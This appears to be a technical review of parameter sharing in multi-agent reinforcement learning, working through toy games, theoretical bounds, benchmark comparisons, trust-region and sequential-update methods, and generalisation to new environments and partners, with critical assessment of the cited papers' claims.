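A made-up game with two agents illustrates which instabilities sharing removes. One agent chooses a number x and the other a number y, and their rewards are

```
first agent:   −(x − b·y − c)²
second agent:  −(y − b·x − c)²
```

The first agent's best choice is b·y + c, so b measures how strongly each agent's best choice depends on the other's choice. When one agent does more, the other should do more if b is positive and less if b is negative. Both rewards reach their maximum of 0 when x = y = c/(1 − b).

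Suppose each agent takes gradient steps that close a tenth of the gap to its current target:

```
x ← x + 0.1 (b·y + c − x)
y ← y + 0.1 (b·x + c − y)
```

Each round of updates multiplies the difference between the agents, x − y, by 1 − 0.1(1 + b). It also multiplies the distance of their average, (x + y)/2, from c/(1 − b) by 1 − 0.1(1 − b). With small steps, the difference therefore shrinks only if b is above −1, and the average settles only if b is below 1. Separate learners converge only if both happen, so b must lie between −1 and 1.

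If the agents share one parameter θ, then x = y = θ and the difference is always zero. The update becomes θ ← θ + 0.1(bθ + c − θ), so θ follows the same path as the average of the separate learners. With small enough steps, θ converges for any b below 1, however negative.

The table follows two runs with c = 1. The separate learners start at 1.00 and 0.80, and the shared parameter at 0.90.

| Updates | b = −1.5, separate (x, y) | b = −1.5, shared | b = 1.5, separate (x, y) | b = 1.5, shared |
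|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00, 0.80 | 0.90 | 1.00, 0.80 | 0.90 |
| 10 | 0.59, 0.27 | 0.43 | 2.73, 2.72 | 2.72 |
| 50 | 1.55, −0.75 | 0.40 | 31.26, 31.26 | 31.26 |
| 100 | 13.55, −12.75 | 0.40 | 379.35, 379.35 | 379.35 |

With b = −1.5, the separate learners first approach the equilibrium at 0.4 and then move apart, each reacting to the other's last move. The shared parameter goes straight to 0.4 because the agents cannot move apart. With b = 1.5, the equilibrium is at −2, but each agent's increase raises the other's target by a larger amount. The separate learners soon become indistinguishable and grow without bound, and the shared parameter grows at the same rate.

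The environment is non-stationary even in the run that succeeds only because of sharing. At the start, with the other agent at 0.9, each agent's target is −1.5 × 0.9 + 1 = −0.35. By the end, the target has risen by 0.75 to 0.4, while the agent's own parameter has fallen by only 0.5, from 0.9 to 0.4. Training succeeds because the target rises as the parameter falls, and the two meet at 0.4.

Sharing also hides the instability without curing it. The rewards in this game have a common potential,

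```
Φ(x, y) = −x² − y² + 2bxy + 2c(x + y)
```

whose slope in x equals the slope of the first agent's reward, and whose slope in y equals that of the second agent's. Separate learners climb Φ over the whole plane, while a shared parameter climbs it only along the line x = y. With b = −1.5, Φ is a saddle. It has a peak at 0.4 along that line, but it rises without limit in the direction where the agents differ. If an engineer trained a shared policy to 0.4 and then continued with separate copies, an initial difference of 0.001 between them would grow to about 0.13 in 100 updates.

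Whether the shared parameter settles also depends on the step size. If it jumps all the way to its target at each update, it goes from 0.9 to −0.35, then to 1.53 and −1.29, in widening swings. With b = −1.5, it settles only if each update closes less than 80% of the gap to its target.

The same example shows that extended transitivity is sufficient for convergence but not necessary. With b = −1.5, switching from 0.9 to −0.1 against an opponent at 0.9 raises an agent's reward from −1.5625 to −0.0625. Switching back to 0.9 against an opponent at −0.1 produces the same gain. A score T would have to be higher at −0.1 than at 0.9 and also lower, which is impossible. Small gradient steps still converge because they never make such large jumps.

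At b = 1.5, θ runs away because the shared gradient omits the effect of each agent's action on the other's reward. At θ = 0.9 each agent's reward is about −2.1, and after ten updates it falls to about −5.6. Each update would raise an agent's reward if the other's action stayed fixed, but both actions change, and both rewards fall. If each agent received the sum of the two rewards, the gradient would include the omitted effect and θ would converge to −2. Two separate learners given the same summed reward would also converge to −2, with suitably small steps.

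The stag hunt game has the same kind of instability. Two hunters each choose between a stag, which they can only catch together, and a hare, which either can catch alone. Suppose a shared stag is worth 4 to each hunter, a hare is worth 3 and a failed stag hunt is worth 0. Hunting stag is then better only if the partner does so with probability above 3/4. Ganguly and colleagues study two hunters that learn at the same time, and argue that exploration noise from the partner can push a learner below this threshold, after which cooperation collapses and does not recover.

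The same threshold applies to a shared policy. If the policy hunts stag with probability 0.7, an agent earns 2.8 on average from hunting stag and 3 from hunting hare, so the update lowers the probability of hunting stag for both hunters. Training on the sum of the agents' rewards lowers the threshold from 0.75 to 0.375, and the policy at 0.7 would learn to cooperate.

### A lower bound on learning time

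Terry and colleagues' argument that sharing reduces non-stationarity the most depends on MAILP, a model defined in *Multi-Agent Informational Learning Processes* (2020). The model leaves out states, actions and rewards, and describes learning as each agent gaining and losing information.

An agent needs information about both the environment and the other agents, in proportions set by the model's coordination coefficients. At each step it gains a fraction of what it still lacks. The fraction depends on a learning rate K and a function Λ, which increases with the amount missing but never exceeds it. With K = 0.1 and the simplest choice, Λ(x) = x, an agent that starts with nothing would have 10% of the information after one step, 19% after two and 27.1% after three. The agent also loses information, because what it knows about the other agents goes out of date as they learn.

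Terry and colleagues use "centralisation" to mean the rate at which agents learn about each other. It is low for independent learners, since they find out about each other only through the effects on their own rewards. Their theorem gives a lower bound on the number of steps learning takes. With the settings used in the paper's figure, the bound is about 699 steps for a centralisation of 0.01, 67 for 0.1 and 1.5 for 1. Full parameter sharing has a centralisation of 1, so it appears to be hundreds of times faster than barely centralised learning.

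This value of 1 is an assumption, not derived from how sharing works. Each agent's network already contains every other agent's policy, which makes the assumption reasonable in one sense, but a network can contain a partner's policy without having adapted to it. A's Q-values come from experience with B's earlier behaviour and stay out of date until new experience corrects them, whether or not A and B use the same weights. In the two-agent game, the shared copies are identical from the start, which is as centralised as learning can be. With b = −1.5 they still need 17 updates to cover 99% of the distance to equilibrium, and with b = 1.5 they never reach it.

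The conclusion would not follow even if the value were right. A lower bound of 1.5 steps rules out learning in one step but allows learning to take a million. Terry and colleagues acknowledged that the bound is not tight. Iterating the model's own equations at a centralisation of 1, with Λ(x) = x, takes about 28 steps, almost twenty times the bound. Within the model, the large bounds do imply that learning with little centralisation must be slow, but they do not show that sharing is fast.

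Terry, Grammel and colleagues (2020) drop the MAILP model and its bound from the later version of the paper, *Parameter Sharing For Heterogeneous Agents in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, which cites work from as late as 2022. They still describe full sharing as the most extreme form of centralised learning. They now prove that a shared policy with agent indication can represent any collection of individual policies, including the best ones. They describe this as a proof that agent indication allows convergence to optimal policies, but it shows only that a suitable shared policy exists. They offer no argument that training will find that policy or that non-stationarity will be any milder during training.

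### More data per update

Steadier training curves may simply reflect less noisy gradient estimates. According to *Guidelines for Applying RL and MARL in Cybersecurity Applications* (2025), sharing can make training more stable because it multiplies the batch size by the number of matching agents, at least where the agents interact in simple ways. This agrees with Vadori and colleagues' derivation, in which more agents give a less noisy estimate of the same gradient. If 64 agents supplied independent estimates, averaging them would cut the random error to an eighth. The learning curve would look smoother even if the exogenous shift were as large as before.

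Recent work does not always separate the two effects. *LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive NPC Behavior in Multi-Agent Combat Games* supports using a shared policy against non-stationarity by citing evidence that such policies, with agent indication, have converged on cooperative tasks with similar agents and required less computation than separate policies. These results are a good reason to use the method, but they are weak evidence of how much the agents' environments shifted during training.

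### Averaging over many neighbours

The hypothesis in *IG-RL* is that variety in the training data "marginalizes out" non-stationarity, because any one crossing's neighbours are only a small part of the average. The following reasoning suggests that this can work only in part. Suppose an update changes the number of cars arriving at each crossing, and split the change at crossing k into a part m, common to all crossings, and a part e_k, peculiar to that one. Then over K crossings

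```
average change = m + (1/K) Σ_k e_k
```

If the peculiar parts are independent, their contribution to the average shrinks in proportion to 1/√K. A single IG-RL batch can include 64 crossings, and at that size a typical peculiar change of 8 cars contributes only about 1 car to the average. A common change of 3 cars contributes 3 however many crossings the batch includes.

Sharing parameters lets a network average over many crossings, but it also makes much of the drift in neighbours' behaviour common to all of them, and averaging cannot remove common drift. With separate networks, neighbours in different places learn different things, so much of their drift should be peculiar to each crossing. However, each network trains only on its own crossing and has nothing to average over. With a shared network, all the neighbours run the same weights. If an update makes the policy hold green lights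 for longer, neighbours in every town do so, and crossings everywhere start to receive larger columns of cars at longer intervals.

Only part of the drift would be common to all crossings, because the same change in weights affects a T-junction differently from a crossing of two avenues, and a light with a long queue differently from one with an empty road. Averaging can reduce the part that differs. However, the crossings in one town influence each other, so a batch of 16 towns offers fewer independent samples than its number of crossings suggests. Averaging also steadies only the direction in which the shared weights move, and the traffic reaching any particular crossing changes as much as before.

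Variety might also help in a way the hypothesis does not mention. A policy trained beside many kinds of neighbour may learn to rely less on what any neighbour does, which in the two-agent game would mean a value of b closer to 0. The coupling between IG-RL's lights may also have been weak to begin with. Each light's reward depends only on its own queues, and the researchers observe that coordination between crossings is limited in this setting, so local information is enough. If the coupling was weak, separate learners would also have been fairly stable, and there would have been little non-stationarity to remove.

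No experiment in *IG-RL* tests the hypothesis directly, but two comparisons bear on it. In one, the generalist and the specialist performed almost equally well in default traffic. If variety had greatly reduced a serious instability, the generalist should have done better. The comparison is not decisive, because the specialist had the advantage of training on the test network.

The researchers attribute the separate learners' poor results to both overfitting and non-stationarity. During training, these learners did much better than the fixed timer and about as well as the greedy rule. They fell to last place only in the test, where episodes were longer and congestion could build up further. Non-stationarity disturbs learning while the neighbours are changing, so its damage should show in training. A drop that appears only under new conditions looks more like overfitting.

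The exogenous shift could be measured directly in the simulator. One could save the shared policy at intervals during training, keep one light on a fixed policy, and run its neighbours on each saved version in turn with the same traffic. The shift would be the change in that light's arrivals from one version to the next. Repeating the measurement at many crossings would show how much of the shift is common to them all, and repeating it with separately trained copies of the same graph network would show whether sharing reduces the shift.

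## Shared and separate networks compared in experiments

Most experiments on parameter sharing compare the returns of one shared network and a set of separate networks trained on the same task. They rarely measure how much each agent's transitions shift during training. Shared networks often get higher returns, but there are several possible causes.

### Benchmark comparisons

Terry and colleagues trained 11 single-agent algorithms on three cooperative tasks, first with parameter sharing and then with a separate network for each agent. In the pursuit task, eight pursuers surround 30 randomly moving evaders. In waterworld, five agents collect food and avoid poison. In multiwalker, three walkers carry a package. The table gives the best average reward, summed over the agents, and the training episodes needed to reach it.

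| Task | Agents | Shared: reward | Shared: episodes | Separate: reward | Separate: episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pursuit | 8 | 621 | 24,000 | 538 | 37,100 |
| Waterworld | 5 | 74 | 6,300 | 18 | 31,800 |
| Multiwalker | 3 | 41 | 9,200 | 38 | 14,600 |

Shared networks earned 15% more reward than separate networks in pursuit, 8% more in multiwalker and four times as much in waterworld. The paper's headline figure, 44 times more reward, compares two shared policies in pursuit, one trained with a modern algorithm and one with an older algorithm. The older algorithm's policy earned 14, less than the 31 a random policy earned. Terry and colleagues conclude that sharing "bypasses nonstationarity", but their experiments recorded only rewards and episodes and did not measure nonstationarity.

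*Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks* (Papoudakis, Schäfer and colleagues, 2020) tested nine algorithms with and without sharing on 25 tasks, including small matrix games, StarCraft battles, a foraging game and a simulated warehouse where robots fetch shelves. The shared networks took each agent's identity as an input (agent indication). On average, sharing raised returns in every group of tasks except the matrix games. These average gains do not look statistically significant, but the gains for several individual pairs of algorithm and task do. In the foraging and warehouse tasks, sharing helped most where rewards were rare, for example on larger grids.

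Some algorithms performed poorly even with shared weights. In a small warehouse with four robots, independent Q-learning with shared weights scored 0.72, while an actor-critic method with shared weights scored 26.34. Papoudakis and colleagues point to Q-learning's replay buffer as the cause, and Gupta and colleagues had given the same explanation for results with their own shared policies. The actor-critic method trained on ten times as many samples, so the comparison is uneven, but it gives no evidence that sharing weights keeps old experience valid.

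Other early results were mixed. In the StarCraft experiments of *Off-Policy Correction For Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021), separate networks learned much faster than a shared actor on easy maps but failed completely on the hardest. Christianos and colleagues, who studied selective sharing, also found that the effect of sharing parameters among all agents depends heavily on the environment.

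In a much larger study, *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Mao and colleagues (2025) examined whether the benefit of parameter sharing holds under disturbances. They ran 82,620 experiments with three algorithms on 18 tasks, covering robot hands, drone swarms, traffic signals and voltage control. They started from a common default, changed one of 15 settings at a time, including whether agents share parameters, and tested the trained policies under 13 kinds of disturbance, such as noisy observations and agents that sometimes act wrongly. Parameter sharing is a standard choice for good cooperative scores, but it could hurt performance under these disturbances. This may be because agents with the same weights make the same mistakes when their observations are wrong in similar ways.

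### More data from the same episode

With n agents, a shared network gets n times as many transitions per episode as each separate network. For four robots in a 500-step episode, that is 2,000 transitions instead of 500. If an untrained robot makes a successful delivery by chance about once in 1,000 episodes, a separate network gets its first reward after about 1,000 episodes and the shared network after about 250. Sharing would therefore help most where rewards are rare, even if it did nothing about non-stationarity. Papoudakis and colleagues attribute the pattern to the larger number of trajectories.

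The reported gains are also large in tasks with fewer agents, where rewards are rarer. If sharing helped mainly by making the other agents' learning more stable, we would expect it to help more with more agents.

In Terry and colleagues' experiments, the shared networks reached their best scores in fewer episodes than the separate networks, but in pursuit and multiwalker they used more experience. In pursuit, the shared network had trained on 8 agents × 24,000 episodes = 192,000 agent-episodes at its best score, against 37,100 for each separate network. In multiwalker, the figures were 27,600 and 14,600. In waterworld, they were nearly equal, at 31,500 and 31,800, yet the shared policy earned four times as much reward. The amount of data cannot explain that gap, but the greater variety in five agents' experience might.

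A shared network also has fewer parameters to learn. *When Do Multi-Agent Systems Outperform?* (2026) analyses this effect by giving each agent's trainable weights an effective dimension, which helps determine how many samples learning needs. Sharing can only shrink the set of policies the learner must search. In this analysis, sharing changes constant factors, while whether several agents learn more efficiently than one depends on the structure of the task, such as whether its subtasks are interdependent.

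Some papers treat more data as if it reduced non-stationarity. In *Scalable Reinforcement Learning Policies for Multi-Agent Control*, Hsu, Jeong and colleagues (2020) train a shared policy for pursuers that track moving targets. They write that sharing reduces non-stationarity because the policy learns from all the agents' experience at once. Their experiments compare the shared policy with a greedy rule, a graph-based method and variants of itself, so they do not test this claim.

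### Sharing experience without sharing weights

To separate the effects of shared data and shared weights, an experiment needs agents that share only one of them. *Experience Sharing Between Cooperative Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2019) notes that Tan had already distinguished between sharing a learned policy and sharing experience. In the 2019 paper's method, each agent keeps its own policy and receives only the experience that is new to it.

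Christianos, Schäfer and Albrecht (2020), in *Shared Experience Actor-Critic for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, ran the most useful comparison. Their method, SEAC, gives every agent its own actor and critic but trains each actor on everyone's experience:

```
loss_i = (loss on agent i's own experience)
         + λ Σ_(k≠i) w_k · (loss on agent k's experience)

w_k = π_i(a_k | o_k) / π_k(a_k | o_k)
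```

The weight w_k corrects for agent k having chosen the action. Suppose light B switches with probability 0.8 in a situation where light A would switch with probability 0.4. When A learns from B's switch, it gives that experience half weight, because the switch appears twice as often in B's data as it would in A's. The researchers set λ to 1 and found that the results hardly depended on it. The extra training added less than 3% to the running time.

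They compared SEAC with separate actor-critic learners and with one shared network, which leaves one of the four possible combinations untested:

| | Trains on one agent's share of experience | Trains on all agents' experience |
|---|---|---|
| Separate weights | Independent actor-critic | SEAC |
| Shared weights | Not tested | Shared-network actor-critic |

In the easiest foraging task, SEAC, the separate learners and the shared network performed about equally well. In a predator-prey task with rare rewards, only SEAC learned to catch the prey. In the hardest warehouse task, SEAC's final return was about 70% above that of the separate learners and about 160% above that of the shared network. SEAC and the separate learners both give each agent its own weights, so the 70% gain must come from the shared experience. SEAC and the shared network both train on all the agents' data, so the 160%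 gap suggests that identical weights hurt performance. SEAC's networks start from different random weights, so its agents explore differently, which may explain part of its lead.

These figures also imply that the separate learners beat the shared network by about half on the hardest warehouse task, even though each separate network had less data. Papoudakis and colleagues later found that sharing did better on average in the warehouse. They tuned every algorithm in that environment and gave the robots a common reward. In the SEAC experiments, the researchers tuned only the separate learners and reused those settings for the other two methods, which may have put the shared network at a disadvantage.

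Shared experience doesn't help every algorithm equally. It had less effect when the SEAC researchers applied it to Q-learning. *Comparative Study of Multi-Agent Actor-Critic Algorithms in Parameterized Action Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies it to three actor-critic algorithms and reports that Greedy Actor-Critic benefited more than the other two.

The untested combination would be easy to run by training a shared network on a random 1/n of the transitions, giving it as much data as each separate learner. If it still did better, the amount of data could not explain the advantage. Steadier behaviour by neighbouring agents would not be the only remaining explanation, though, because the shared network would also have fewer parameters to learn and more varied experience.

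### Measuring the drift itself

*Emergent Coordination and Phase Structure in Independent Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* attempts a more direct measurement. Its agents share one Q-network with agent indication and walk to a single goal on a grid. The paper uses the variance of the temporal-difference error, the gap between the network's estimate and its update target, as a proxy for drift in each agent's transition probabilities. This variance rose with grid size and generally with crowding. The agents reliably reached the goal together only on small, sparsely occupied grids, so full sharing evidently did not guarantee stable learning.

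Without the identity codes, the variance stayed low throughout training. The paper concludes that the drift had disappeared, because identical agents face identical transition probabilities. But probabilities that are the same for every agent can still change over time, as the targets do in the two-agent game with a shared parameter. Coordination also disappeared, so the errors may have been small because the agents learned little. The experiment had no separate networks, so it cannot show whether sharing reduced the drift.

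Li, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Dealing with Non-Stationarity in MARL via Trust-Region Decomposition*, propose a measure that depends only on how far policies move. For agent i, they compare the joint policy of all the other agents before and after an update:

```
d_i = max_o KL( π_−i(· | o) ‖ π′_−i(· | o) )
```

Here π_−i is the joint policy of every agent except i, and o is the joint observation. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are the same and grows as they become more different. The maximum is at the observation where the other agents' behaviour changes most. Learning is δ_i-stationary for agent i if d_i never exceeds δ_i, and the δ of the whole system is the average of its agents' δ_i.

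The researchers prove that an update can then change agent i's transition probabilities by at most 2 ln 2 · √δ_i in total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities two distributions assign to the same event. The same limit applies to changes in the rewards if their absolute value is below 1.

Suppose an update raises the probability that light B releases a column of cars from 0.2 to 0.25. The divergence is 0.007, so the probability of any event at A can change by at most about 0.12. If a column reaches A whenever B releases one, the true change is 0.05. If nine neighbours, acting independently, each change by the same amount, their divergences add up to 0.063 and the limit rises to about 0.35.

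These numbers are the same whether the nine neighbours run one network or nine. Sharing lowers δ only if it makes the policy changes smaller, for instance through less noisy updates. δ would stay at zero only if the agents stopped learning, so an algorithm has to trade stability against learning speed. Li, Wang and colleagues also prove that limiting the change in the joint policy limits the average of the d_i, so an algorithm need not control each agent's view separately.

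### Limits on how far the agents move together

Proximal policy optimisation limits each update using the probability ratio, which is an action's new probability divided by its old one. With a clipping range of 0.2, raising a good action's ratio above 1.2 does not increase the training objective further.

That limit is weaker for a team. If ten agents act independently, the ratio for their joint action is the product of their ten ratios. When each agent raises the probability of its own action by a factor of 1.2, the joint action becomes 1.2¹⁰ ≈ 6.2 times as likely. To keep the joint ratio to 1.2, each agent could use a ratio of only 1.2^(1/10) ≈ 1.018. These figures are for the worst case, in which every agent moves towards the same joint action. Shared weights may bring a team closer to it, because one update tends to move agents with similar observations in the same direction.

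Sun and colleagues derive a limit of this kind from a bound on the change in agent k's expected return J:

```
J(π′_k) − J(π_k) ≥ 1/(1−γ) · [ Σ_j U_k(π′_j) − 2Nγξα / (1−γ) ]
```

U_k(π′_j) is the gain that agent j's update appears to offer on agent k's experience. N is the number of agents, and ξ is the largest possible size of the advantage, which is how much better or worse an action is than the policy's average. α is the sum of the total variation changes of all N policies, so every agent's update adds to the penalty. Sun and colleagues keep α within a fixed budget by dividing the budget by N. With a budget of 0.2 and ten agents, each agent gets 0.02, which corresponds to a ratio of about 1.02, close to the 1.018 above.

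The theorem supports the idea of a common budget better than it supports a guarantee of improvement. The gains U average an advantage of at most ξ over the changes in action probabilities, so their sum is at most 2ξα. The penalty is Nγ/(1−γ) times that maximum. With two agents and γ = 0.9, that factor is 18, so the bound cannot guarantee an improvement, however small the update.

Sun and colleagues trained shared policies on StarCraft maps with different numbers of agents. With a clipping range of 0.1, returns rose steadily on four maps. With ranges of 0.5 and 1.0, returns plateaued early, especially with 10 or 27 agents. They recommend ranges of 0.03 to 0.08 for the larger teams, but a range of 0.01 slowed learning too much for teams of five and eight. The best range depended strongly on team size, which suggests that sharing parameters did not remove the effect of other agents' updates.

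Clipping the joint ratio worked better than clipping each agent's ratio, even with 27 agents. Sun and colleagues suspect that splitting the budget for policy change evenly among agents is inefficient, and Li, Wang and colleagues give an example. Suppose traffic lights A and B are neighbours and light C is across town. An equal split restricts C's learning even though C doesn't affect the others, and it lets A and B interfere with each other too much. Li, Wang and colleagues' algorithm, MAMT, learns how large a change to allow each agent.

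### Updating the agents in turn

Another way to handle the other agents' updates is to let the agents learn one after another. Heterogeneous-agent proximal policy optimisation, or HAPPO, does this for teams with a common reward. It splits the joint advantage A, which measures how much better a joint action is than the team's average, into one term per agent:

```
A(s, a) = A_1(s, a_1) + A_2(s, a_1, a_2) + … + A_n(s, a_1, …, a_n)
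```

A_2 measures what the second agent's action adds, given the first agent's action. The agents update their policies in turn, each taking into account the new policies of the agents before it. An agent that leaves its policy unchanged contributes zero, so its best update contributes at least zero. The sum of the contributions is therefore never negative, and in theory the team's return cannot fall.

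This argument assumes that each update changes only one agent's policy. Feng, Xing and colleagues (2023) point out in *FP3O* that shared weights violate this assumption. When B updates the shared network, A's policy also changes, after A has chosen its best update. B's objective limits how far B's policy moves but not how far A's does, and Feng and colleagues found that the resulting policy changes could be excessive.

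In a small example of this failure, two agents choose numbers x and y, both starting at 0, and receive the common reward −(x + y − 1)². With separate weights, the first agent moves to x = 1, which raises the reward from −1 to 0, and the second agent has no reason to move. With one shared parameter, the first agent's update moves both numbers to 1, so the reward stays at −1. The second agent's best response to x = 1 is y = 0, so its update moves both numbers back to 0, and the cycle repeats forever. If each update moved only a tenth of the way to the best response, the parameter would settle at 0.5, where the reward is 0.

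FP3O updates the agents in two stages instead of relying on small steps alone. All agents first update independently and in parallel. Each then updates again to account for the others' changes, using an objective designed to keep the improvement guarantee under full, partial or no parameter sharing. The practical algorithm approximates this procedure, and Feng and colleagues report that it outperformed strong baselines on StarCraft tasks and simulated robots.

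Sequential updating can also produce noisy estimates. To avoid collecting new data after every update, HAPPO reuses the old data and weights each sample by the product of the earlier agents' probability ratios. Le and Ta (2026), in *Low Variance Trust Region Optimization with Independent Actors and Sequential Updates*, show that the variance of these estimates can grow exponentially with an agent's place in the order. In their constructed example, the expected weight for agent m is at least 1.5^(m−1)/2, which is about 328 for the seventeenth agent. On a simulated humanoid robot controlled by 17 agents with separate networks, the variance reached a million. To reduce it, they cap the product of ratios at 1.

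Le and Ta also tested HAPPO with shared weights on three StarCraft maps. Its results varied more between runs than those of any other method, and on one map some runs did not converge. The capped version was the most stable on all three maps and performed competitively. Le and Ta explain that a bad update from one agent damages the whole team when the agents share weights, but only that agent when their networks are separate.

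HAPPO was also unstable with separate networks on a map with 27 agents, so sharing is not the only cause of instability. The cap reduces the noise in the estimates but does not stop one agent's update from changing the others' policies. Its success suggests that noise, amplified by sharing, caused much of the instability on these maps. Le and Ta's convergence proof assumes that each agent's policy changes only on its own turn, so the capped version is not guaranteed to converge under shared weights either.

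## Generalising to new environments and new partners

After training, a shared policy may have to work in a new environment or with agents it did not train with. Most researchers treat these as separate problems, but some recent experiments suggest that training in many environments also prepares a policy for unfamiliar partners, at least under certain conditions.

### The average over a family

Suppose a designer has a program that generates environments from a family, producing environment m with probability p(m). Let V_m(π) be the expected return in m when every agent there follows policy π. The designer wants a high average return over the whole family but can train only on a sample of L environments:

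```
goal:      J_p(π) = E_(m ~ p) [ V_m(π) ]
training:  Ĵ(π)   = (1/L) Σ_i V_(m_i)(π)
```

The generalisation gap is the difference between Ĵ(π) and J_p(π). Researchers estimate J_p(π) by testing the policy on held-out environments from the same generator. Ĵ(π) tends to be higher because training selects weights that suit the training sample, including its quirks. A small gap does not imply good performance, since a policy that fails everywhere also has no gap.

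The generator may also differ from the place where the policy will work. If real environments follow a distribution q, the total shortfall has two parts:

```
Ĵ(π) − J_q(π) = [ Ĵ(π) − J_p(π) ] + [ J_p(π) − J_q(π) ]
```

Training on more generated environments narrows the gap between a policy's performance on its training environments and on new ones from the same generator. It does not narrow the gap between generated environments and those where the policy will be used. Suppose a traffic policy averages a reward of −4 at four-way crossings and −10 at T-junctions. If nine in ten generated junctions are four-way crossings and the rest are T-junctions, its average is −4.6. In a city where half the junctions are T-junctions and the rest four-way crossings, the same policy averages −7. Testing it on more generated towns would not reveal this drop, because they would have the same mix of junctions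 as the training towns.

An experiment with warehouse robots in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Deadlock Handling among Autonomous Mobile Robots* (2025) illustrates how much the choice of training layouts matters. A policy trained on one layout had a success rate of 34.3%. Adding a structurally different layout, with the same total number of training steps, raised this to 57.9%. Adding several layouts chosen for their many conflicts lowered it to 9.7%. Each figure comes from one training run, so the exact sizes of these effects are uncertain, but training on difficult layouts evidently worked less well than training on representative ones.

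### Measuring the gap with several agents

Researchers in single-agent reinforcement learning studied this problem first and found that procedural generation, in which a program produces large numbers of levels, helped policies generalise. McKee, Leibo and colleagues (2021) applied the same measurements to games with several agents in *Quantifying the effects of environment and population diversity in multi-agent reinforcement learning*.

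The researchers used four grid-world games. In one, six players harvest apples, which grow back only if other apples remain nearby. In another, eight players must reach their goals through narrow passages without colliding. The others are a cooking game for two players and a capture-the-flag game between teams of two. In the main experiment, a single policy controlled all the players during training, so the agents shared all their parameters. The researchers varied the number of training levels from 1 to 10,000 and tested each policy on 100 new levels.

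In all four games, scores on new levels improved as the number of training levels grew, and the gap approached zero at about 1,000 levels. Even 10 levels gave a clear improvement over one. For some policies, the improvement came with lower scores on the levels they had trained on. The table gives Elo ratings, the measure of playing strength used in chess, from matches between the capture-the-flag policies.

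| Training levels | Rating on a training level | Rating on new levels |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 604 | 258 |
| 10 | 882 | 773 |
| 100 | 1,245 | 1,248 |
| 1,000 | 1,142 | 1,349 |
| 10,000 | 1,124 | 1,369 |

The policy trained on 10,000 levels performed best on new levels, but on the training level it scored 121 points lower than the policy trained on 100.

In the apple game, one agent's score can be hard to interpret because it depends on its companions' restraint as well as its own skill. Apples grow back only when players leave some behind. An agent earned the most when it had trained on one level and its five companions had trained on 10,000, and the least when this was reversed.

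McKee and colleagues also varied the partners by training populations of one to eight separate policies on a single level, and up to 16 in capture the flag. Larger populations behaved more diversely in every game. They produced better players in the cooking game and capture the flag, but made no difference to how well agents played the apple and navigation games.

Such differences may arise partly because partners matter more in some settings than in others. Chen, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Interaction Level Between Agents Helps Cost-efficient Generalization in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, measure this with the mutual information between an agent's reward and its partner's choice of policy, given the agent's own policy. Suppose a partner is equally likely to follow either of two policies. The measure is 1 bit if the agent always earns 10 with one and 0 with the other,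 and zero if it always earns 10 with both, in which case practising with varied partners wastes computation. Across four games with four maps each, the measure correlated strongly with how much varied partners helped. Dividing a fixed training budget among the maps according to this measure gave higher average rewards than dividing the budget equally.

### Private conventions

Many experiments on unfamiliar partners use a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, which Micah Carroll and colleagues adapted for *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019). Two cooks share a small grid kitchen. They put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps, put the soup in a dish and serve it. Each delivery gives both cooks a reward of 20. At each step, a cook can move in one of four directions, stand still or interact with the object it faces.

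A policy that trains with copies of itself tends to settle on arbitrary conventions. In a ring-shaped kitchen, two cooks can avoid collisions by both walking clockwise or both walking anticlockwise. Whichever direction emerges first in training becomes fixed because neither cook gains by changing alone. A clockwise cook from one training run then collides with an anticlockwise cook from another.

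To measure such failures, researchers train S policies from different random seeds and pair every policy with every other. If J(i, j) is the average return when policy i takes the first cook's place and policy j the second's, then

```
self-play score  = average of J(i, i) over all i
cross-play score = average of J(i, j) over all i ≠ j
```

Training with full parameter sharing maximises J(i, i) for each seed separately. Nothing in that objective rewards a high J(i, j).

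Agents trained with different random seeds are a convenient substitute for independent partners, whose designers would also write their own code. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, tested this substitute on a cooperative card game by varying implementation details such as the learning-rate schedule and the weight initialisation. Cross-play scores averaged 4.89 between agents from the same implementation and 4.85 between agents from different implementations. The test covered one game and one algorithm, which was designed to avoid arbitrary conventions.

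*Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Ni, Stepputtis and colleagues, 2026) uses a signalling game that shows how badly a private convention can work with a new partner. In each of 16 rounds, Alice sees a number from 1 to 4 and chooses one of four letters. Bob sees the letter and guesses the number, for a reward of 1 if he is right and −1 if he is wrong. Either player can also bail out for 0, and Bob learns the true number after each round. Alice and Bob can agree on any of 24 one-to-one codes, and a pair that trained together can score 16. If Bob meets an Alice with a random code and keeps using his own, he guesses right one time in four on average, so his expected score is −8.

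A Bob who adapted would do far better. He could bail out whenever he saw a new letter, remember the number it stood for, and work out the fourth letter by elimination. He would lose at most three rounds and score at least 13 with any Alice. Ni and colleagues found that a single network trained with many Alices did not learn to adapt this well. As the pool of training partners grew, it moved closer to a fixed compromise. They got better results by training several specialists, each for a group of similar partners, and choosing among them during play based on the partner's apparent intentions.

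Cross-play can fail because a policy meets unfamiliar situations, as well as because partners' conventions clash. *OvercookedV2* (Gessler, Ellis et al., 2025) shows this with a game in which Alice sees a cat or a dog and presses a button, which lights an odd- or even-numbered bulb depending on the animal. Bob can always tell the animal from the bulb, whichever button Alice presses. Yet policies trained in self-play failed with new partners because each Bob had seen only the few bulbs that his own Alice used. A Bob trained with an Alice who pressed buttons at random succeeded with every partner.

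To see how much of Overcooked's difficulty is of this sort, Gessler and colleagues started training episodes from situations that arose when separately trained policies played together. Each policy still trained only with itself. Cross-play scores rose from 59 to 140 in one kitchen, 96 to 198 in another and 138 to 193 in a third. They conclude that Overcooked mainly tests whether a policy has seen enough situations. This is only partly convincing, since gaps of 44 and 71 points between self-play and cross-play remained in the first two kitchens.

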